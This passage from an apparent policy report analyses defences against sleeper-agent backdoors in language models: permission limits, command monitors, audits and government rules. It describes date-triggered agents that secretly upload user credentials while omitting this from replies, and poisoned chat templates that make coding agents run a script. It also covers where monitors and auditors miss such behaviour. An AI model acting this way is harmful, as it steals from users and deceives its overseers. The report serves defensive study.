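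These studies measured unintentional errors, and a backdoor planted in one company's model may not exist in another's. They still matter for sleeper agents because the other models have to detect the sabotage, and a subtle flaw that one reviewer misses is likely to get past the next. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also reports that company names and model designs are poor guides to whether models fail independently, so developers should measure this. They can plant a varied set of backdoors, run every check on each, and count how often the checks miss the same ones. Ghanem expects checks of a different kind to share fewer blind spots with AI reviewers. For example, a conventional program that scans code for known types of flaw isn't built from the web pages the model was trained on.

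### Limiting what a compromised model can do

An organisation that buys a model usually can't inspect how the developer trained it, but it can limit what the model is allowed to do. These limits reduce V, the value to the attacker of a successful attempt, even if nobody finds the backdoor. Suppose the attacker fears no penalty, spends 10, and faces checks that catch half of attempts. If the limits cut V from 100 to 20, the attacker's expected gain falls from 40 to zero.

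Restricting a model's permissions can limit the damage it does. A bank's coding model may need to read one repository and propose changes to it, but it doesn't need passwords to live systems or an open internet connection. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five malicious models, found by the security firm malspark, that users had downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November. In three of them, the attackers had altered the chat templates to instruct coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". An agent that couldn't run commands couldn't have followed that instruction. The attackers left the models' weights unchanged, but the same restriction would stop a backdoor in the weights from running a script.

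A person should approve consequential actions such as payments, deletions, new access rights and code releases. If people have to approve everything, they will probably stop reading the requests. The approver also needs to see the exact action, because a sleeper agent can leave the harmful part out of its summary.

The organisation should log each prompt, action and output, along with the exact model version, in storage that the agent can't alter. If researchers later discover a trigger, staff can search the logs for it and find out what the agent did.

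If a bank divides its work among three vendors, a backdoor in one model reaches only part of its systems. But using three models raises the chance that at least one is compromised. If each has a 1 percent chance, the chance for the three together is about 3 percent. The models can also check each other's work, which raises d, but the bank then pays for the work more than once. The bank has to know where each model came from, since two vendors may have started from the same open model. In *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*, Townsend (2026) reports on Cisco research showing that a country-of-origin label can hide what a model inherited from earlier ones.

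An organisation can prepare for a discovery like the one in the nine-month scenario by labelling everything a model writes with the model's version. If that model proves compromised, staff can withdraw its permissions, switch to another vendor, and review its code, starting with the code that handles logins and payments. Replacing flawed code quickly gives the attacker less time to exploit it.

### SilentCall and monitoring of actions

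Restricting permissions doesn't help when the agent needs permission to take the harmful action, so the organisation has to check the actions themselves. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on sleeper agents they had built from two open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Once the system date reached 2026, the agents did what the user asked and also uploaded the user's credentials. The backdoor worked on at least 99.6 percent of requests with the trigger, and at the standard setting no reply mentioned the upload.

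Their monitor checks each command before it runs. A small classifier first rates the command without seeing the conversation. If it rates the command critical, a language model judge reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the command. The researchers tested the monitor on 10,007 commands, 3,181 of them malicious.

| Monitor | Malicious commands caught | Legitimate commands wrongly flagged | Average delay |
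|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100 percent | 16.35 percent | 4 milliseconds |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100 percent | 1.73 percent | 520 milliseconds |
| With GPT-5 nano as judge | 100 percent | 0.67 percent | 1,990 milliseconds |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94 percent | 0.73 percent | 658 milliseconds |

The smallest judge cleared two malicious commands that the classifier had flagged. In both cases the user was asking about cloud storage credentials, so the upload looked relevant. Adding a layer can therefore make detection worse if the new layer can overrule the old one.

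All 3,181 malicious commands carried the same payload, so the 100 percent figures show only that the monitor recognised one blatant theft in many different conversations. It might not notice a coding agent that writes a subtle flaw into a login page, because saving a file is an ordinary command. False alarms would also take up staff time. At the 1.73 percent rate, an agent that ran 10,000 legitimate commands a day would set off about 173. The delay should be shorter in ordinary use than in the test, at roughly 0.2 seconds per command, because nearly a third of the test commands were malicious and all of those went to the judge.

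The experiment also gives a small test of whether the judges' errors are independent. When the two Qwen judges each reviewed every command, they flagged 827 legitimate ones between them, and both flagged 113 of these. If their errors had been independent, both would have flagged only about 32.

Pallakonda and colleagues tried three other defences. The first raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. At the highest setting, the sleeper agents uploaded credentials in response to 2 to 4 percent of ordinary prompts without the trigger, while clean versions never did so in 12,000 trials at high temperatures. Anyone with the weights can run this test without knowing the trigger, but the researchers recognised the uploads by searching for text they already knew. The second defence measured how far the weights had moved from the original model. The poisoned weights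 had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as those of a clean version trained with the same recipe. A buyer would need that recipe to make the comparison, and a dishonest publisher could misstate it. The third defence, a set of standard safety and factuality benchmarks, did not reliably distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones.

### What the defences cost

Researchers have measured the resources these defences need in different units and on different models, so the defences can't be ranked directly. The differences are still large enough to guide spending.

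| Defence | Main effect | Known or estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing files during download | Raises C | Less than 0.1 percent more delivery time |
| Second-person review of every change | Raises C | About 12 full-time staff for 300 researchers, as a rough estimate |
| Filtering post-training data by gradients | Raises C and d | About an hour on eight GPUs for 939,343 examples, and the loss of a fifth of them |
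| Testing 25 principals under 100 conditions | Raises d | 50,000 automated audits, before controls |
| AI agents inspecting the weights | Raises d | Up to two hours per checkpoint |
| Training that auditors can replay exactly | Raises d | 1.13 to 5 times the normal training time, plus the replays |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Raises d | About 13 minutes for one small fine-tuning step |
| Monitoring an agent's commands | Raises d and lowers V | About half a second per command, and 1.73 percent false alarms |
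| Three models doing the same work | Raises d | About three times the running cost |

Hash checks and command monitoring are cheap enough for most organisations to use now. There is no comparable cost figure for restricting permissions, but removing access a model doesn't need should require little more than setup time. Only the developer can make training replayable. Attackers spend far less on the backdoor itself, since an AI agent can plant one in a small model for under $30. To make the attack expensive, defenders have to raise the cost of access and the risk of getting caught.

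### Why defenders may have the advantage

Banerjee gives five reasons why secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, but cautions that defending against them may still be hard.

First, defenders can run the attack themselves and study the traces it leaves. Attackers also want to confirm that the loyalty took hold, so they need a way to detect it. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, but the Lazarus experiment lends it some support because knowledge of the attack made the detector much less prone to false alarms. Attackers can also practise against the defenders' methods, as several successful evasions have shown.

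Second, Banerjee expects attackers to use a company's own automated AI researchers, because training a loyalty into a model would be too difficult for one person. The attacker would have to instruct those systems in something close to plain language, so the company could monitor the instructions. This check seems sound for ordinary employees, but it is less reliable against executives, who he says can bypass monitoring, or against anyone who can do the work with a model outside the company.

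Banerjee's third reason is that one actor is unlikely to compromise every developer. If Claude were secretly loyal to someone, GPT and Gemini probably wouldn't be, and they could flag its suspicious work. Accidental misalignment, by contrast, might affect all three. This is an advantage, though shared blind spots weaken it, and poisoned web pages could reach several developers. He also thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead, which would leave no equally capable model to check its models.

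Fourth, catching an attacker once can prevent that person from trying again. A company can dismiss a researcher who planted a secret loyalty in a model, and prosecutors can bring charges, whereas retraining a misaligned model may reproduce the problem. Fifth, auditors can test for a short list of principals by name, though the black-box audits of secretly loyal models rarely succeeded when the auditors had only a name.

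### Attackers with little to fear

The case against deterrence is that the most dangerous attackers may face little or no penalty. Nobody can punish an attacker who hasn't been identified, so the penalty in the formula falls as the chance of identification falls. The table shows the attacker's expected gain in the running example, where V is 100 and C is 10 unless stated otherwise.

| Attacker's situation | Independent checks, 94 percent caught | Shared weakness, 50 percent caught |
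|---|---|---|
| Certain to pay a penalty of 50 if caught | −51 | 15 |
| Investigators identify one culprit in five | −13 | 35 |
| No penalty at all | −4 | 40 |
| No penalty, and preparation costs only 1 | 5 | 49 |

Good independent checks make the attack unprofitable even without a penalty, as long as preparation takes substantial resources. The attacker loses V whenever defenders stop the attack in time, even if nobody identifies the attacker. But if there is no penalty and preparation takes few resources, even a 94 percent detection rate isn't enough to make the attack unprofitable. An attacker who fears no penalty can also keep trying. Ten independent attempts, each with a 6.25 percent chance of success, have a 48 percent chance of succeeding at least once, unless the first failure alerts the defenders and they improve their checks.

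An outsider who poisons public web pages is hard to punish, because they can publish under a false name and there is no employee to arrest. The recent malicious models came from two pseudonymous accounts. But uncertainty about the result works against such attackers. In 161 training runs, Pallakonda and colleagues never got a reliable backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Near that threshold, four runs with almost identical training error produced backdoors that worked between 23 and 99.7 percent of the time. An outsider can't find out how well their backdoor works until the developer releases the model.

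States can put much more into preparation and may not fear punishment. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Banerjee concedes that his fourth advantage is weaker against states, because they are hard to prosecute or to keep out of a network. Still, Banerjee and Aarne note that a failed operation can bring diplomatic damage, sanctions and retaliation, and that states may not want to waste their limited supply of secret software flaws. Getting caught could also expose an agent the state spent years placing inside a company. These risks may deter a routine operation, but they seem small compared with the value of controlling a model that writes much of a rival's software.

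Insiders have much more to lose personally, so a moderate chance of detection may be enough to stop most of them. But the law is not entirely clear. Banerjee and Aarne write that US economic espionage law plainly applies when a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the main computer fraud statute, but as far as they know, no court has tested that statute against an employee who subverts a model using access the company granted.

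Layered checks are least effective against an insider who controls several of them. Someone who can approve the data, change the filter and choose the auditors faces fewer obstacles than the number of checks suggests. Dividing those powers among different people makes the checks more independent, and customers can reduce the damage by limiting permissions and using several vendors. These measures offer little protection against a chief executive who can override the company's controls and use its most capable model internally, where no customer sets the permissions.

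## What governments require and propose

A chief executive who can overrule everyone inside the company still has to answer to governments. Governments can require checks by law or contract, or ask companies to do them voluntarily. Most of their measures so far deal with AI security in general, and a company could satisfy several of them without looking for planted behaviour.

### The EU's AI Act

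The European Union's AI Act mentions poisoning by name only in its rules for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires providers of those systems to take appropriate measures against data poisoning and "model poisoning", which means tampering with pre-trained components. A company that built a credit-scoring system on a downloaded model would have to consider whether someone had tampered with that model.

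Many sleeper agents would fall outside this rule. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mostly by their use, such as hiring, credit scoring or running power grids, so an ordinary coding assistant usually isn't covered. Systems built only for military or national security purposes are exempt from the whole Act. Article 15 also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that fits someone who poisons web pages better than it fits an executive who plants a secret loyalty.

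These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under that timetable, the Act's clearest rule on poisoning might not apply for another year.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, they have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must document where their training data came from and how they filtered it, and give these records to the EU's AI Office on request. This covers the record-keeping part of a data audit. Free open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of systemic-risk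 models must also test them, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. These duties cover security in general and don't mention backdoors.

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) helps developers show that they comply with the law. Its security commitment mainly covers theft and unauthorised access or release, but its measures against insiders include checking training data for signs of tampering. The code doesn't specify how much of the poisoned data a check must catch.

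Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to demand documents may be the most useful against sleeper agents, because an inspector who only tests the finished model has as much trouble finding a trigger as any other auditor. Inspections also require skilled staff, and a commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu supports expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people.

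### US defence law

The United States has no comparable federal law for civilian models, but Congress has legislated on the AI that the military uses. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Three sections deal with tampering or sabotage: *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025).

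| Section | Who must act | Threats it names | Deadlines in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | The Pentagon | Model tampering and supply-chain attacks | A policy by mid-June 2026 and a report to Congress by 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | The Pentagon, then its AI contractors | Data poisoning, tampering and insiders | A progress update by mid-June 2026, but no date for the finished framework |
| 6601 | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Theft or sabotage by foreign states | None |

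Section 1512 requires standards for auditing and monitoring AI systems to protect their integrity, but it applies only to the Pentagon's own practices. Section 1513 will also bind companies, because it requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and make contractors follow it. According to *CMMC for AI?*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the framework will become part of the defence procurement rules and of CMMC, an existing security certification for contractors.

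The definition of what contractors must protect includes a model's weights, training data and source code, and the software for judging whether the model is trustworthy, so it would cover a poisoned monitor as well as a poisoned model. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) connects both sections to the threat of an insider or outsider poisoning training data so that a trigger makes a military model misbehave.

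Section 1513 doesn't specify an audit method or a detection rate. It also directs the Pentagon to weigh security against delays to AI development, so officials could decide that replayable training or lengthy audits would delay it too much.

These rules apply only to companies that work for the Pentagon, but those include some of the most important developers. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their models on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Civilian customers would also benefit if a company trained its military and civilian models on the same protected systems.

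Section 6601 requires the NSA to write guidance, but companies don't have to follow it. Although the section describes the guidance as a defence against theft, the guidance must also cover sabotage and threats to integrity.

Other parts of the act concern general oversight. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for Section 1513, describes a team that will set up a standard assessment of the Pentagon's models. Lawfare describes a committee of senior officials on future AI. The team and the committee could both examine planted behaviour, though that is not their specific task.

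### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

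1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met administration officials on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed on. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the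 standards they will check, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

#### Whether the auditors will look for tampering

The auditors' remit does not clearly include integrity. Mascellino lists the risks as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or access systems in unintended ways. The White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, similarly refers to alignment and unexpected access.

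An auditor could reasonably treat a secret loyalty as a failure of alignment, or planted password-stealing behavior as unintended access. But neither account mentions a duty to look for backdoors, so a company that has never searched for one might still get a good report.

The board committee could be the most useful safeguard against a disloyal executive, because the auditors report to it directly. Its usefulness depends on how independent its members are in practice. At Meta, for example, the chief executive also chairs the board.

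#### Enforcement and false assurance

The commitments are voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce them. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that AI companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

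A narrow audit could do harm if customers mistook it for a general endorsement. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may audit a model, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might have helped design the controls under review, or might agree to leave a major risk out of scope. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and reports that state what the auditor did not examine. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by another auditor, makes a similar case for rules and argues that they would also protect careful auditors from being undercut. Both auditors work for firms that could gain from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these questions open.

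The best way to guard against false assurance about sleeper agents would be to test the auditors. A company could give them several models, some with backdoors planted by a third party, and publish how many backdoors they found and how many clean models they wrongly flagged. People could then see if an auditor had missed nine out of ten backdoors, and would be much less likely to be misled by that auditor's certificate.

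### Two proposals aimed at sleeper agents

In an August 2025 essay for IFP, Evan Miyazono proposed that the US government create an AI Security Office, starting with a $250 million pilot. A red team, which plays the attacker, would test how well leading AI companies protect their training data and finished models. A blue team would assess the available defences and identify what is missing.

The office would have fewer than 200 full-time staff, and about 80 percent of the work would go to AI companies, startups and other outsiders. The secretaries of commerce and defence would choose its director, and a branch in Silicon Valley would help it recruit. If the pilot went well, Congress could expand it into a programme of several billion dollars.

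Miyazono argued that nobody else had both the motive and the means. AI companies were racing to improve their models, nonprofits were too small, and IARPA's TrojAI programme was working on the right problem but lacked enough money and close contact with frontier developers. Anthropic's probes had already detected simple sleeper agents in 2024, so his claim that there were no known strategies for detecting or preventing them was too strong. The harder kinds remain unsolved.

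Banerjee and Aarne made four recommendations in their IAPS report:

- **Red-team exercises.** Intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' systems, while private specialists who already had access would try to poison models.
- **Security standards.** NIST would write voluntary standards against both theft and tampering, with three levels of protection based on RAND's top three.
- **An information-sharing centre.** Developers would report attacks, and agencies would tell them who was behind similar ones.
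- **Research programmes.** Government research agencies would hire three managers to run programmes on detecting subverted models, securing infrastructure and controlling deployed AI.

The exercises would use two kinds of team because few people are expert in both computer intrusion and machine learning. The teams would attack copies of a developer's training systems, since poisoning a real training run could ruin it. They would start with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose some of these advantages in each round. This would show how much protection a developer needs before its staff can detect and block an attack.

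One or two companies would volunteer in the first year. By the third year, the government could require all frontier developers with large federal contracts to take part. Banerjee and Aarne admit that they don't know how to run a realistic test of pretraining data poisoning, because the planted behaviour would have to survive every later stage of training.

#### Eligible Receiver 97

Both proposals take as their model Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 Pentagon exercise in which an NSA team simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools and ordinary equipment. The team exposed serious weaknesses, and the government responded by creating a task force to defend military networks. That task force later developed into US Cyber Command. Miyazono, Banerjee and Aarne hope that a convincing demonstration would again lead to lasting reforms.

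The comparison is imperfect because someone who breaks into a network usually knows immediately that it worked, while someone who poisons a dataset has to wait for a model to train on it. Known methods can also fix many network weaknesses, but none can reliably remove a backdoor that nobody has identified. An exercise could therefore prove that a company is vulnerable without showing how to protect it. It would still measure how well a frontier developer's full set of defences works against a determined attacker, which most published experiments don't do.

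#### What became of them

IFP still says on its page that its projects need people to build them, so the AI Security Office appears to remain a proposal. Some government policies partly match Banerjee and Aarne's IAPS recommendations, but each policy is narrower than what they proposed.

In June 2026, the president ordered the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find and fix software flaws, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The IAPS centre would instead share intelligence about attacks on AI developers. The Pentagon's framework under Section 1513, which Congress passed before the IAPS report appeared, could partly overlap with the NIST standards, but only for defence contractors. The accord's auditors don't replace red-team exercises either, because trying to poison a model isn't one of their stated tasks.

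### Bills before Congress

Binding federal rules for civilian models would require a new law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had passed by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Possible effect on sleeper agents |
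|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Depends on what the evaluations include |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | Little, unless evaluators can examine the training data and weights |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Evaluators could see how a model was trained, and developers would have a financial reason to look for backdoors |

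These powers cover dangerous models in general and don't specifically address planted behaviour. Evaluators inside a company might be the most useful, because an executive would find it harder to exclude them than to choose a lenient auditor. Liability could be complicated if a foreign state had planted the backdoor, because the developer might argue that it was also a victim.

The prospects for any of these proposals are uncertain. Duball wrote in September that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

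### Buying models, including foreign ones

A government can also protect itself by refusing to buy a model that fails its requirements. Banerjee and Aarne see this as a way to give companies a strong incentive without regulating them, and their proposed NIST standards could serve as a benchmark for purchases.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 deals with tampering more directly than the accord does. According to the White House's summary, agencies must ensure that nobody, including the vendor, can disable, degrade or modify an AI system without prior approval if American forces depend on it. This would cover a model swap or a malicious update, but not obviously a backdoor that was already there when the military received the model. The approval process would need to be fast, because a vendor that discovered a backdoor might need permission to fix it.

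The memorandum also calls for models from several vendors. This could limit the damage from any one compromised model.

#### Tests of Chinese models

The US government's July 2025 policy plan (listed in the policy database AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*) called for evaluating foreign models, including for possible backdoors. That September, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation found that agents built on one DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

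These results are good reasons not to give a DeepSeek agent sensitive work, but they aren't evidence of a sleeper agent. Following planted instructions shows that the agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, not that someone tampered with it. A consistent political slant can come from open compliance with Chinese law, and Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least worrying form of subversion because ordinary tests can detect it. The government's published comparison is therefore strongest on the problem easiest to find. A test for a narrow trigger would look more like CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek's code.

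The 2026 NDAA also restricts the Pentagon's use of AI from DeepSeek and certain other foreign companies. Section 1512 calls for the department to assess the risks of authorised and unauthorised AI software, including models from countries of concern. LawAI reports that drafts of the 2027 act contain further provisions on AI procurement and adversaries' AI.

A ban on AI from particular countries is simple to apply and doesn't require anyone to find a backdoor. But it can miss American products built on Chinese models, and it does nothing about an American insider or poisoned web pages that an American company collects.

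#### Who decides what is neutral

Tests for political slant can become political. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma that models must not favour. A future administration could choose a different example, and companies seeking federal contracts might train their models to suit whoever is in office.

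The order does contain an idea that could help detect secret loyalties. It tells developers not to intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Auditors could use the same name-swapping tests as for secret loyalties to look for favouritism that the developer hasn't disclosed. Because these audits would focus on secrecy, officials wouldn't have to decide which political opinions are correct.

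Auditors would still have to choose which names to compare and how large a difference matters. Publishing the method would let outsiders challenge those choices, though some test questions would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train models to pass them.

### Cost and secrecy

Developers may object that integrity checks slow them down while foreign competitors keep working at full speed. Congress accepted part of this argument when it told the Pentagon to weigh the harm that delay could cause. Desai also warns that expensive audits could shut out smaller companies, and wants requirements to match the risk.

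Banerjee and Aarne propose applying their security recommendations only to frontier developers and introducing protections in stages, starting with those that can stop criminals and insiders. They don't expect protection against the most capable states until better technology exists. Miyazono's pilot would cost the government a modest $250 million, about 6 percent of the $4.3 billion in potential Pentagon AI contracts that Banerjee and Aarne cite for August 2023. Hash checks are cheap but exact replay is expensive, so the cost to companies depends on which checks a rule requires.

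Deciding what to keep secret is harder. Banerjee and Aarne want to classify the results of red-team exercises because a published list of weaknesses would help attackers. The participating companies would share only anonymised lessons among themselves, so customers couldn't know which company had failed. Miyazono would let his office classify or declassify tools and data on a schedule announced in advance, which could at least keep embarrassing results from staying secret indefinitely. A government could also publish how many attacks succeeded and how long they took to detect, without revealing how they worked.

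A further risk is that intelligence agencies allowed to practise these attacks would learn how to plant a sleeper agent in a frontier model. Using copies of the training systems would reduce the danger of real damage, but the agencies would keep the knowledge. Developers could insist that the agencies delete every poisoned model and dataset afterwards, and that an outside inspector confirm the deletion. Foreign customers would probably want that assurance most.
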